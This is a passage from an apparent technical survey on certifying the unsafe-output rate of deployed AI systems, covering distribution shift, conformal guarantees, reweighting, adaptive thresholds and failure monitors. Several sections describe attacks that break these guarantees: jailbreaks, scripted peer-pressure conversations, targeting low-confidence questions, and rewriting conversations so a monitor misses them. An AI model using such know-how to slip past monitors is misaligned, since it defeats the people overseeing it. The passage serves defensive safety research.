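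Searching the tree of possible answers is not a practical way to get a guaranteed upper bound on the unsafe-output rate. In principle, a developer could add up the probabilities of answers known to be safe and subtract the total from one. To certify a rate of at most one in a million, those answers would have to account for at least 99.9999% of the probability. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 × 10^−10, so reaching that total would take billions of such answers.

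### Who decides what rate is acceptable?

A log can show which upper bounds on the failure rate are achievable, but it can't determine which of them is low enough to be acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority make that decision. Before any testing, the authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then have to show that an upper bound on the failure rate meets that target. The paper compares the target to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility.

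Levy and Perl take their target from aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10^−9 per hour. They apply the same figure to a car's emergency braking system as an illustration, without test results. The figure is much harder to verify than Levy and Perl suggest. They use Hoeffding's bound, which they acknowledge is conservative. Getting its margin down to 10^−9 with 99% confidence takes about 2.3 × 10^18 tests, or 73 years at a billion tests a second. Clopper and Pearson's rule would need 4.6 billion tests without a failure for the same limit and confidence.

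The target is also set per hour, while the tests measure failures per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if any single misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 3 × 10^−14.

The proposed tests also introduce an estimate, because they vary an input at random, fit a normal distribution to the model's scores, and calculate the failure probability from its tail. In one check on text with typing errors, the scores didn't follow a normal distribution, but the method still estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times a target of 10^−9. These problems don't affect the case for having an authority set the target, but they do suggest that the authority should choose the number with the available evidence in mind, or accept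 evidence other than test counts.

The EU's AI Act does not set such a number. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires a risk management process and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Levy and Perl point out that neither specifies what form the evidence must take. The Act leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation, so these articles would not apply directly to Levy and Perl's braking example.

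These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. Systems on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments add no acceptable failure rate, but they require the European Commission to request technical standards without undue delay, and those standards could in principle contain numerical limits.

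One objection to a single overall rate is that it depends on the mix of test cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. At the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, it is 90.7%. An authority that lists the permitted inputs therefore also has to specify how often each kind occurs. Levy and Perl partly address this by dividing the total failure budget among conditions such as glare or a scratched lens, weighted by how often a car encounters them.

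It may also be too early to choose an acceptable failure rate. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that acceptable thresholds are hard to define when people have to infer how severe a harm would be before it happens. Developers often fall back on showing that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which may never have passed a formal safety test. Lee and colleagues favour safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case can combine a statistical bound with other evidence, such as tests showing that a model lacks the ability to cause a certain harm. Kaur recommends that when a harm is too rare to certify by testing, developers say so in their reports and name the other evidence they rely on.

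## What happens to the guarantee when deployment differs from the logs?

A certificate bounds the unsafe rate for the distribution that produced the log, and deployment rarely matches that distribution exactly. To see what can differ, write p(x) for the share of traffic made up of request x, and r(x) for the probability that the system handles x unsafely. The unsafe rate is then

R = Σ p(x) r(x), summed over all requests.

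Deployment can change p, r or both.

| Shift | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | A company launches its assistant in Poland, but the log contains no Polish requests | p |
| A different share of dangerous requests | A pharmacy chain adds the assistant to its app, and questions about medicines rise from 2% to 10% of traffic | p |
| The same requests with different outcomes | A regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug, so last month's safe answer is now dangerous | r |
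| Different model settings | The developer raises the temperature, or serves a compressed copy of the model to save memory | r |
| Deliberate attack | Someone searches for prompts that break the assistant's rules, or plants false messages in the material it reads | p, r or both |

In the pharmacy example, suppose 10% of answers about medicines are unsafe and all other answers are safe. The unsafe rate is then 0.2% in the log and 1% in deployment, although the assistant answers each request as before. Statisticians call a change in p alone covariate shift.

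### Adding the distance to the certificate

Let P be the distribution of logged episodes and Q the distribution of deployment episodes. An episode here includes the request, anything else the system reads, the output, and whether the output is unsafe. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

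It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. "The episode is unsafe" is one of these events, so its probability differs between P and Q by at most d. Therefore

unsafe rate under Q ≤ unsafe rate under P + d(P, Q).

If U is a 95% upper bound on the unsafe-output rate in the logged distribution, then U + d is a 95% upper bound on the rate in deployment, provided the developer knows d.

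A clean log of 1,000 episodes gives U = 0.30%. If 2% of deployment traffic is wholly new and the other 98% follows the logged distribution, then d is at most 2% and the bound rises to 2.30%. Adding the two parts directly gives almost the same figure, 0.98 × 0.30% + 2% = 2.29%. This calculation assumes that every new request leads to an unsafe output, because the log contains no evidence against that possibility.

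The inequality also holds for graded losses between 0 and 1, as Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023) show in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*. The expected loss is the average, over all levels t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. Each of these probabilities changes by at most d, so the expected loss also changes by at most d.

The distance is added to the bound, so it matters most for rare failures. If 0.1% of traffic is new, a certified bound of one in a million rises to about one in a thousand. A longer log can't fix this because it lowers only U.

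The inequality can also be very loose. In the pharmacy example, d is 8 percentage points if the mix of requests within each group stays the same. The inequality therefore allows an unsafe rate of 8.2%, when the true rate is 1%, because it covers the case where every additional medicine question gets an unsafe answer. A developer who knows that no request is more than five times as common as in the logs can use a better bound. The unsafe rate can be at most five times the rate in the logs, which is 1% here, the same as the true rate.

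If r stays the same, the developer only needs to compare the requests in the logs with those in deployment. The unsafe rate is then the expected value of a fixed function r(x) between 0 and 1, so the argument for graded losses applies, with d as the distance between the two distributions of requests. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which studies when reasoning models should withhold answers, uses this step for a system that doesn't change how it generates and checks answers. If r changes, the unsafe rate can rise from 0% to 100% even if the distribution of requests stays the same.

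### Why the log cannot supply the distance

The log contains only episodes from P, so it provides no information about how far away Q is. Collecting deployment requests adds data from Q, but this may not be enough to give a useful bound on the distance d. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves that, for continuous distributions, any 95% upper bound on d that makes no assumptions must equal 1, the largest possible distance, at least 95% of the time. This is true for samples of any size, even if P and Q are identical. Two samples from continuous distributions almost never share a value, so the data can't rule out that P and Q have no values in common.

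Text is discrete, but the number of possible texts, K, is enormous. Hore and Barber cite results showing that, in the worst case, even telling identical distributions from ones a fixed distance apart takes on the order of K^(2/3) samples. For prompts of 100 word pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, this is about 10^333 samples. For an assistant that accepts only 500 fixed questions, it is about 63 before any constant factor, so the comparison may be practical.

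Lower bounds on d are much easier to get. Suppose none of 1,000 logged requests is in Polish, but 60 of 1,000 deployment requests are. Clopper-Pearson limits, using δ/2 for each, put the Polish share below 0.37% in the logged distribution and above 4.6% in deployment, so d is at least 4.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. A comparison like this can show that traffic has changed, but not that it has stayed the same.

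Hore and Barber propose a "blurred" distance, which compares the distributions after adding random noise to both and allows upper bounds without assumptions. But blurring can only reduce the distance, so a small blurred distance limits the unsafe rate only if small changes to a request barely affect the outcome. Jailbreaks violate this condition because a few added words can change the outcome completely.

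### The matching result for conformal prediction

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give the corresponding result for conformal coverage, the probability that a prediction set contains the true label. Let Z be the sequence of n logged episodes followed by the next one, and let Z^i be the same sequence after the next episode and the i-th logged one swap places. If the episodes are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change the distribution. Otherwise, the coverage of split conformal prediction is at least

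1 − α − [d(Z, Z^1) + … + d(Z, Z^n)]/(n + 1).

For independent episodes, each distance d(Z, Z^i) is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the two swapped episodes, because a swap changes two positions in the sequence. If 2% of deployment traffic is wholly new, the distance between the logged and deployment distributions is 0.02, and a 95% guarantee falls to about 91%. The bound is tighter if all the logged episodes come from one distribution. The chance that the next score exceeds any given threshold then rises by at most 0.02, so coverage is at least 93%.

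The result by Barber and colleagues is more useful when the traffic drifted while the log was growing. Suppose the distribution moves by 0.001% with each episode, so that the distance to the next episode is 1% for the first of 1,000 logged episodes and 0.001% for the last. The average distance is 0.5%, and coverage falls by at most one percentage point. The paper also proves a sharper version that measures the distances between conformal scores instead of whole episodes, so a change in traffic that leaves the scores alone does not lower the guaranteed coverage. Farinhas and colleagues extend the result to conformal risk control, where they add the same penalty to the target for the expected loss.

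These bounds limit how much coverage can fall, but it may not fall at all. It did fall in experiments by Barber and colleagues. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 85.2% of the time on Australian electricity data collected over two and a half years. Coverage was 89.9% when the researchers shuffled the same data, so the order of the data caused the loss. In a test on the 2020 US election, the researchers used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote elsewhere. The intervals contained the true change in only 74.3% of the other counties.

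Similar failures occur with language models. *Conformal Selective Acting* tested standard methods on streams of questions whose difficulty changed over time. On medical exam questions with a 20% error limit, the error rate with Learn then Test thresholds exceeded the limit in all ten runs. On grade-school maths with a 5% limit, the error rate with conformal risk control exceeded the limit in all ten runs of two streams, at 5.4% in one and 14.6% in the other.

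### Certifying under a stated maximum shift

Users can't determine the distance from data, but they can state the largest shift that the certificate should tolerate. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt at this for text generated by retrieval-augmented models, which look up relevant examples in a database before answering. Its theorem allows any loss between 0 and 1, but the loss in the experiments measured how little an output's wording overlapped with a reference text, so it reflected quality and not safety.

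C-RAG measures the shift by the Hellinger distance H, defined by

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(z) Q(z)), summed over all possible episodes z.

Like total variation, H runs from 0 to 1. The user states a maximum distance ρ. If the logged distribution has an expected loss of R and a variance of V, and ρ is not too large, the expected loss after the shift is at most

R + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) √V.

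The example with 2% wholly new traffic has a Hellinger distance of about 0.10. With an unsafe rate of 0.30%, the formula gives an upper bound of 3.8%, compared with 2.3% from total variation. The Hellinger bound is higher because it also covers other shifts within a distance of 0.10, including ones that make known failures much more common. At ρ = 0.2, the bound rises to 11%.

C-RAG must also estimate R and V from the log, and the margins for these estimates add far more to the bound than the shift does. For a clean log of 1,000 episodes and δ = 5%, the bound is about 13% with no shift and about 18% with ρ = 0.10. For yes-or-no labels, the rate determines the variance, so an auditor could put Clopper and Pearson's 0.30% into the formula above and get a much tighter bound of 3.8%, with the same confidence and permitted shift. C-RAG's theorem is also worded too strongly, since it is stated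 as a limit on the loss of a single new output but the proof bounds only the average loss.

Kang and colleagues tested C-RAG with Llama-7b on four text-generation datasets. The bounds stayed above the average losses they measured, rose roughly linearly with ρ, and remained informative up to ρ = 0.2. However, the researchers created the shifts by randomly reweighting existing test examples, so they knew the distance exactly and no new kind of request appeared. In deployment, the user would have to assume a value of ρ and justify it.

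### The same questions with different model settings

A developer can break a conformal guarantee without any change in traffic. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four tasks with fixed answer options. Each model ran in 12 settings, combining four temperatures from 0.5 to 2 with three levels of quantization (16, 8 and 4 bits). Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The prediction sets had a coverage target of 90%.

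The table shows average coverage across the eight models when they ran with 4-bit numbers at a temperature of 0.5.

| Task | Calibrated in the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

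On the fourth task, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, but six of the eight models still fell below the target under the worst calibration setting.

Temperature alone can do this. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the correct one a probability of 20% at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 makes the probabilities more even, so the correct answer gets 33%, while lowering it to 0.5 makes them more extreme, so the correct answer gets 6%. A threshold calibrated at 2 might keep every answer with a probability of at least 30%. It would include the correct answer at that temperature and exclude it at 0.5, although the wrong answer is more likely at both.

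The inequality also gives a lower bound on the distance between the score distributions when the loss of coverage is known. On MMLU-Pro, worst-case coverage was about 39 points below the target, so the score distributions in the two settings must have been at least that far apart on average, even though the distance between the questions was zero.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either the temperature or the quantization is enough to cause failures. Their averages don't fully separate the two effects, because even when they fix the deployment temperature, the mismatched calibration settings include other temperatures. Temperature probably caused most of the failure on MMLU-Pro, because averaging over all three quantization levels in deployment, at the same temperature of 0.5, gave 64.8% instead of 63.9%.

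A developer also can't assume that one model's result will hold for another. With 4-bit numbers and an average over deployment temperatures, the worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14 ranged from 22% to 89% across models. Some mismatches raised coverage above the target. These tests concern conformal scores. A certificate based on counts of unsafe outputs doesn't use such scores, but it still depends on settings such as numerical precision and temperature because they affect the unsafe rate.

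### The same questions under social pressure

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters while each answered multiple-choice questions alone. It then repeated the questions with the same settings, adding only an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. When the invented models disagreed or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, unanimous wrong answers reduced coverage to 69.8%.

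The effect depended on the model. With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90% while Qwen2.5-7B fell to 61%. Both models were about equally confident when answering alone, but the pressure lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.15 for Gemma and 0.75 for Qwen.

An attacker can do more harm by choosing which questions to attack. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities to make one predictor and attacked the 10% of questions on which it was least confident, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. By the total variation inequality, an attack on 10% of episodes can lower overall coverage by at most ten percentage points, but coverage within that 10% can fall much further.

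They also tested a safety rule that lets a system act only when its prediction set contains a single answer, and otherwise refers the question to a person. When the pressure changed the predictor's top answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12.1% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, which was the largest model in the study and the most confident when answering alone, the figure was 71.4%.

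The study used multiple-choice questions and scripted conversations, and did not attack a working multi-agent system. It still shows that a guarantee calibrated on a model working alone may not hold once the model reads other agents' messages.

### What unlabelled requests reveal

Unlabelled requests contain information about p but not about r. A developer can therefore notice the arrival of Polish requests, or the rise in questions about medicines, without labelling any outputs. The new maximum dose doesn't appear in the requests, and only fresh labels that use the new limit would reveal the problem. A change of temperature or quantization doesn't appear in the requests either, but the developer can find it in the system's configuration records, and it may also change the model's confidence in its answers.

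A rise in the share of dangerous requests is visible only if those requests look different from safe ones. Account owners and thieves may use the same words to ask how to reset a password. If the share of thieves grows, the unsafe rate can rise while the text of the requests stays the same.

Whether an attack is visible depends on what the developer records. A monitor that reads only the questions cannot detect the social pressure in the study by Hu and Su, but one that also reads the surrounding conversation could. An attacker can then rewrite the conversation to look more ordinary, so the developer has no fixed distribution Q to compare with the log.

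Even a shift that is visible in the requests can be too rare to notice. If 0.5% of traffic is new and always leads to unsafe outputs, it adds more to the unsafe rate than the entire certified bound of 0.30%. Yet a sample of 500 deployment requests has an 8% chance of containing none of it. A large shift, on the other hand, may be harmless. The assistant could be just as safe in Polish, but the developer would need labelled Polish episodes to find out.

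## Can reweighting, online updating or monitoring restore the guarantee?

When traffic changes, a developer can reweight the old log to resemble the new traffic, use online updating to move the threshold after each new outcome, or monitor fresh outcomes and withdraw the certificate when failures rise. Reweighting needs no new labels, but it corrects only for a change in the mix of requests. Online updating and monitoring can respond to any change that raises the failure rate, but only as fast as labels arrive.

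### Reweighting the log

In the pharmacy example, questions about medicines rose from 2% to 10% of traffic, so each logged medicine question should now count five times as much. In general, if a request x makes up a share p(x) of logged traffic and q(x) of deployment traffic, its weight is

w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The unsafe rate in deployment is Σ q(x) r(x), which equals Σ p(x) w(x) r(x), so the weighted average of the logged labels estimates it. Suppose a log of 1,000 episodes contains 20 medicine questions, two of them with unsafe answers, and no other failures. The plain average is 0.2%. With a weight of 5 on medicine questions, the weighted average is 2 × 5/1,000, or 1%.

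Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, brought these weights into conformal prediction. Imagine shuffling the n logged episodes together with the new one and asking which is the new one. Without a shift, all n+1 are equally likely. With a shift, the probability for episode i is proportional to q(x_i) times the p(x_j) of all the others. That is w(x_i) times a product that is the same for every episode, so the probability is

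w(x_i) / [w(x_1) + … + w(x_{n+1})].

The outcome probabilities r(x) cancel only if they are the same in the log and in deployment. The developer then picks the lowest threshold such that logged episodes scoring at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight, where the total includes the new request's weight. The new request's score is at or below this threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

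Suppose reviewers give each of the 1,000 answers a harm score, and the 20 medicine answers score higher than all the others. The ordinary 95% threshold is the 951st lowest score. In deployment, every medicine answer and about 3% of the other answers exceed it, which is 12.7% of all answers instead of 5%. With weights, the 980 other answers account for only 900 of the total weight of about 1,000, so the threshold rises to the 11th lowest medicine score. About 4.8% of deployment answers then exceed it.

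Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, with a coverage target of 90%. After they shifted the test data, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time. With the true weights, coverage was 90.8%, although it varied more between random splits.

### Large weights and small samples

Coverage varies more because a weighted log carries less information than its length suggests. A common formula for the effective sample size is

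(Σ w(x_i))² / Σ w(x_i)².

The pharmacy log has an effective size of 754 episodes. If only two of the 1,000 logged questions had been about medicines, their weights would be 50 and the effective size would be 172. A new medicine question would then have 4.8% of the total weight, so no finite threshold could meet a target below 4.8%.

The formula is too optimistic when failures are concentrated in the group that has grown. The pharmacy log contains 20 medicine questions, the number expected in 200 deployment episodes. To get a PAC certificate, the developer can bound each group's failure rate separately, using half of δ for each, and weight the bounds by the groups' new proportions. Clopper and Pearson's rule gives 31.7% for medicine questions and 0.38% for the rest, so the overall bound is 0.10 × 31.7% + 0.90 × 0.38%, or 3.5%. A fresh log of 1,000 deployment episodes with ten failures would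 give a bound of 1.7%.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives a PAC version of weighted conformal prediction that uses a stricter level than the target. In one of its examples, a small group of requests has a weight of 21 and all others have a weight of 0.99. Bounds that depend only on the largest weight treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller, which is too conservative for failures spread over all traffic but about right for failures confined to the small group. These weights imply that the group makes up roughly 0.05% of logged requests. A log of 1,000 requests therefore contains 0.5 from the group on average, the same as 48 fresh requests from deployment would.

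### When the developer has to estimate the weights

Tibshirani and colleagues knew the weights because they had created the shift. A developer usually has to estimate them from unlabelled requests. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured the difference this makes. Their models sorted users' requests into categories and acted only on predictions above a confidence threshold, with a target of at least 90% correct. They then raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the categories, to 30%.

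With the old threshold, 75.3% of the predictions that the models acted on were correct. Exact weights raised this to 93.5%, but the models then acted on only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, they acted on 68.7% of requests, but 86.7% of those predictions were correct, which is below the target.

Priye and colleagues also simulated a change in outcomes by turning some confident correct predictions into errors without altering the requests. Reweighting had no effect because p and q were identical, so every weight was 1. When they changed 5% of outcomes, recalibrating on fresh labels brought precision back to 91.3%, and the models acted on 51.7% of requests. When they changed 10%, no threshold could be certified and the models stopped acting.

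Estimated weights can also fail without any visible sign. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested reweighting on four models that label prompts as harmful or harmless. A simple classifier estimated the weights by learning to tell 300 old prompts from new ones, using the safety models' internal representations (lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers). For three of the four models, it separated the two groups perfectly, so every old prompt got the minimum weight of 0.1, as if none resembled the new traffic. Reweighting with equal weights changes almost nothing, yet the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which looks ideal.

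On a set of public jailbreak prompts, compressing the representations to 32 numbers raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for the safety model Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. This is weak evidence that reweighting can restore the guarantee. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the log contained no examples of the kind that needed more weight. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets. A set that contains both "harmful" and "harmless" is always right, so the higher coverage may have come from more sets containing both labels.

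If drift is gradual, a developer can give recent episodes more weight instead of estimating q. Farinhas and colleagues use weights such as 0.99 raised to the power of an episode's age. Old episodes then add little to the penalty for drift, but they also provide little evidence. The 0.99 weights add up to at most 99 however long the log is, so conformal risk control with yes-or-no losses can't support a target below 1%.

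### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no attempt to model the shift. Their method computes each prediction set at a working level α_t, then corrects that level once the outcome is known:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size, set to 0.005 in the paper. An error lowers α_t, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises α_t slightly.

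The level can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the prediction set contains every possible outcome, so the next update must raise α_t. Above 1, the set is empty and the next update must lower it. Adding up the first T updates cancels all the intermediate levels and leaves

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of errors).

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the average error rate differs from α by at most

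(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

This is pure arithmetic, so it holds for any sequence of episodes, including one that an attacker chooses.

With a target and starting level of 1%, the formula allows a gap of 20 percentage points after 1,000 episodes. A safety user cares only about too many errors, and the same argument gives a much tighter bound on those. The number of errors is at most αT + (α_1 + γ)/γ, which is 13 in 1,000 episodes. To stay within this bound, a safety filter that works this way would withhold everything once α_t falls below zero, which happens after three errors in quick succession. With a target of 0.1% and the same step size, a single error at the start would shut the system down for the next 799 episodes. A smaller step size avoids such shutdowns but adapts more slowly.

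A guarantee on the long-run average barely limits the error rate over the next day or week. Suppose the method makes no errors in its first 19,800 episodes. At a 1% target, α_t climbs from 0.01 to 1, and the method could then make about 200 errors in a row before α_t fell below zero. The error rate over the whole period would still be about 1%. A rule that ignored the data could also satisfy the guarantee by listing every possible outcome 99 times out of 100 and none the hundredth time.

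Gibbs and Candès also proved a result about short-term coverage. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) explains that this result relied on three assumptions that are unreasonable in practice, including a known size of shift. That paper removes them, but its bound can be read as a bound on local coverage only if the error rate changes smoothly with the level. Later work also varies the step size. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), steps that shrink at a suitable rate keep the long-run guarantee for fixed, bounded scores and let the threshold stabilize when the data are i.i.d.

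In practice the method can work well when outcomes arrive quickly. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of share prices, with a 90% coverage target. Coverage over two-year windows stayed as close to 90% as independent coin tosses with that probability would. A fixed level failed badly for some shares, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. (The four shares they plot are ones they picked from 12 because the fixed level clearly failed on them.)

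Each day's stock market volatility can be observed without human review, but an AI developer may need a person to read the output before err_t is known. If labels arrive 1,000 episodes late, the system can fail 1,000 times before the first correction.

### Monitoring for a rise in failures

A monitor leaves the threshold alone and tests whether the certificate is still true. The earlier betting test can do this with its bets reversed. The auditor labels a random sample of new episodes, and an episode with loss r multiplies the auditor's wealth by

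1 + κ(r − α),

where κ is between 0 and 1/α. As long as every episode's expected loss is at most α, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, by Ville's inequality. If it does reach 1/δ, the auditor withdraws the certificate.

The next table gives approximate delays for α = 1% and δ = 5% if the auditor labels 5% of episodes. The calculations assume that the wealth is 1 when the rate rises and that the auditor uses the best bet for the new rate, so real delays would usually be longer.

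| New unsafe rate | Labelled episodes before the alarm | All episodes before the alarm | Unsafe outputs in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 770 | 15,300 | 310 |
| 5% | 73 | 1,450 | 73 |
| 10% | 21 | 410 | 41 |

Labeling delays add to this. If the system handles 100,000 episodes a day with a 2% unsafe rate and reviewers take a day to label them, another 2,000 unsafe outputs go out in the meantime.

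*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes such a monitor. It compares the risk in labelled deployment data with the risk in the calibration data and raises an alarm only after a statistically significant increase. An influx of Polish requests that didn't raise the risk would therefore not count against the system. The test limits false alarms under any form of shift, and it works even when labels are delayed or cover only some episodes.

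Limiting a monitor's false alarms does not limit how often it fails to raise an alarm when it should, so the absence of an alarm doesn't renew the certificate. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), which builds on this work, tests the average risk since deployment began, so it can be slow to detect a recent increase. If the unsafe rate is 0.5% for 10,000 episodes and then jumps to 2%, that average takes another 5,000 episodes to pass 1%. Other monitors track the current risk instead.

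Priye and colleagues show that monitoring can be slow to detect small changes. Their monitor labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. When 2.5% of outcomes changed, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If a probe is one request, 2,000 probes would have given the monitor only about 100 labels.

Several methods try to reduce the number of true labels needed. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* monitors for a rise in the number of inputs that cross a threshold meant to indicate errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines some true labels with an auxiliary model's predictions, as in prediction-powered inference. The first method would miss a change like the new maximum dose, but the second can detect it because it uses some true labels.

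*WATCH* (2025) combines monitoring with reweighting. It runs a betting test on weighted conformal scores, so it can adapt to a change in the mix of requests while still checking for other changes.

### Sixteen moves to a new dataset

Kotte compared a fixed threshold, an adaptive threshold and a monitor on language models applied to a new dataset without recalibration. In one case, the task changed from extracting names in news articles to extracting them from social media. The comparison covered 16 combinations of model and dataset change. The target was an average loss of at most 10% among released outputs. Without a filter, the models' average loss on the new data was between 40% and 84%.

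The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of the 16 cases. The adaptive threshold also missed it in 14 cases at each of seven step sizes. When either threshold met the target, the system released almost nothing.

The adaptive result says less than it seems to, because the published update moves the threshold the wrong way. Kotte's system releases an output if its confidence is at or above λ, and the update is

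λ_t = λ_{t−1} + γ(α − loss).

A high loss therefore lowers the threshold and releases more outputs, which is consistent with the results. In one case, the adaptive system released 99% of a model's outputs at an average loss of 53%. A correct update would have kept raising the threshold until the system withheld most of them.

Correcting the sign would probably not have met the target either. The update counts a withheld output as zero loss, so it controls the leak rate, not the released-output rate. Kotte points out that the loss among released outputs then settles near α divided by the share released. With a 10% target and a quarter of outputs released, that loss would be about 40%.

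The monitor met the target in all 16 cases. It keeps a confidence sequence for each threshold and releases an output only at a threshold whose upper bound is already below the target. On data where the target was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of outputs. It needs a label for every output, including the withheld ones, and Kotte argues that these labels make a guarantee possible under arbitrary shift.

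That argument doesn't hold, because the adversary in Kotte's proof that labels on released outputs alone are not enough also defeats a monitor that sees every label. The adversary makes the first released output a failure, and the monitor still has to release that output before its label arrives. The monitor did well here because the new data were bad from the start, so the evidence never supported certifying a threshold. If 10,000 safe episodes came first and every output then failed, the monitor could release several hundred failures before the running average came near 10%.

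### Watching scores instead of labels

A monitor that needs no labels can react much faster. Leong's monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with an earlier set and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompts with adversarial suffixes. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised its alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. When it used the latest 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

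These changes were easy to detect because the traffic switched at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. When new prompts were mixed with the old ones, the same test detected them reliably only if they made up at least about 20% of the traffic. In a simulation, a cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4%, but it took about 930 prompts.

The monitor also raised more false alarms when harmless prompts were more varied. False alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a stream of harmless prompts that Leong built from five sources, including code, creative writing and general conversation. A developer can reduce false alarms by calibrating on representative traffic, but still needs labels to find out whether an alarm reflects an increase in mistakes.

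### A fresh sample for every batch

The most dependable way to restore the guarantee is to draw a new log from the new distribution. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, does this for power grids. Grid operators want to know whether losing any single line would overload another. Fully simulating each case is slow, so they use a quick approximation to decide which simulations to skip.

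Thresholds set from historical data failed when the grid came under stress. Although the limit was 15%, 50% to 86% of the skipped cases on two of the three test grids were overloads. Adaptive updating couldn't bring the rate below about 50% on the largest grid. The approximation gave a safe score to 97% of the cases there, all of which were overloads, so no threshold on that score could separate them.

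Manoharan's method runs full simulations on a random sample of the current cases, then uses fixed-sequence testing and the Clopper-Pearson bound to choose a threshold. It skips the remaining cases below the threshold and fully simulates those above it. The overload rate among skipped cases stayed within the limit on all three grids, and the operators needed 29% to 75% fewer full simulations. With a poor approximation, the method requires more full simulations but remains valid, because the sample comes from the cases that the certificate covers.

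An AI developer could do the same with outputs that can wait, such as a night's batch of code changes. Reviewers would label a random sample, and the developer would release the rest only if the bound met the target. At a 1% target, each batch needs at least 299 safe labels, which takes about five hours at one a minute. A chat assistant has to answer before anyone can review a sample of the same traffic, so its certificate always depends on new requests resembling the last ones labelled.

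## Can logs of one system certify a changed one?

Developers often replace the model behind an assistant, rewrite the standing instructions in its prompt, or tighten a safety rule. Any of these can change how the system handles requests, even if users keep sending the same ones. In the earlier notation for changed traffic, p(x) stays the same and r(x) changes.

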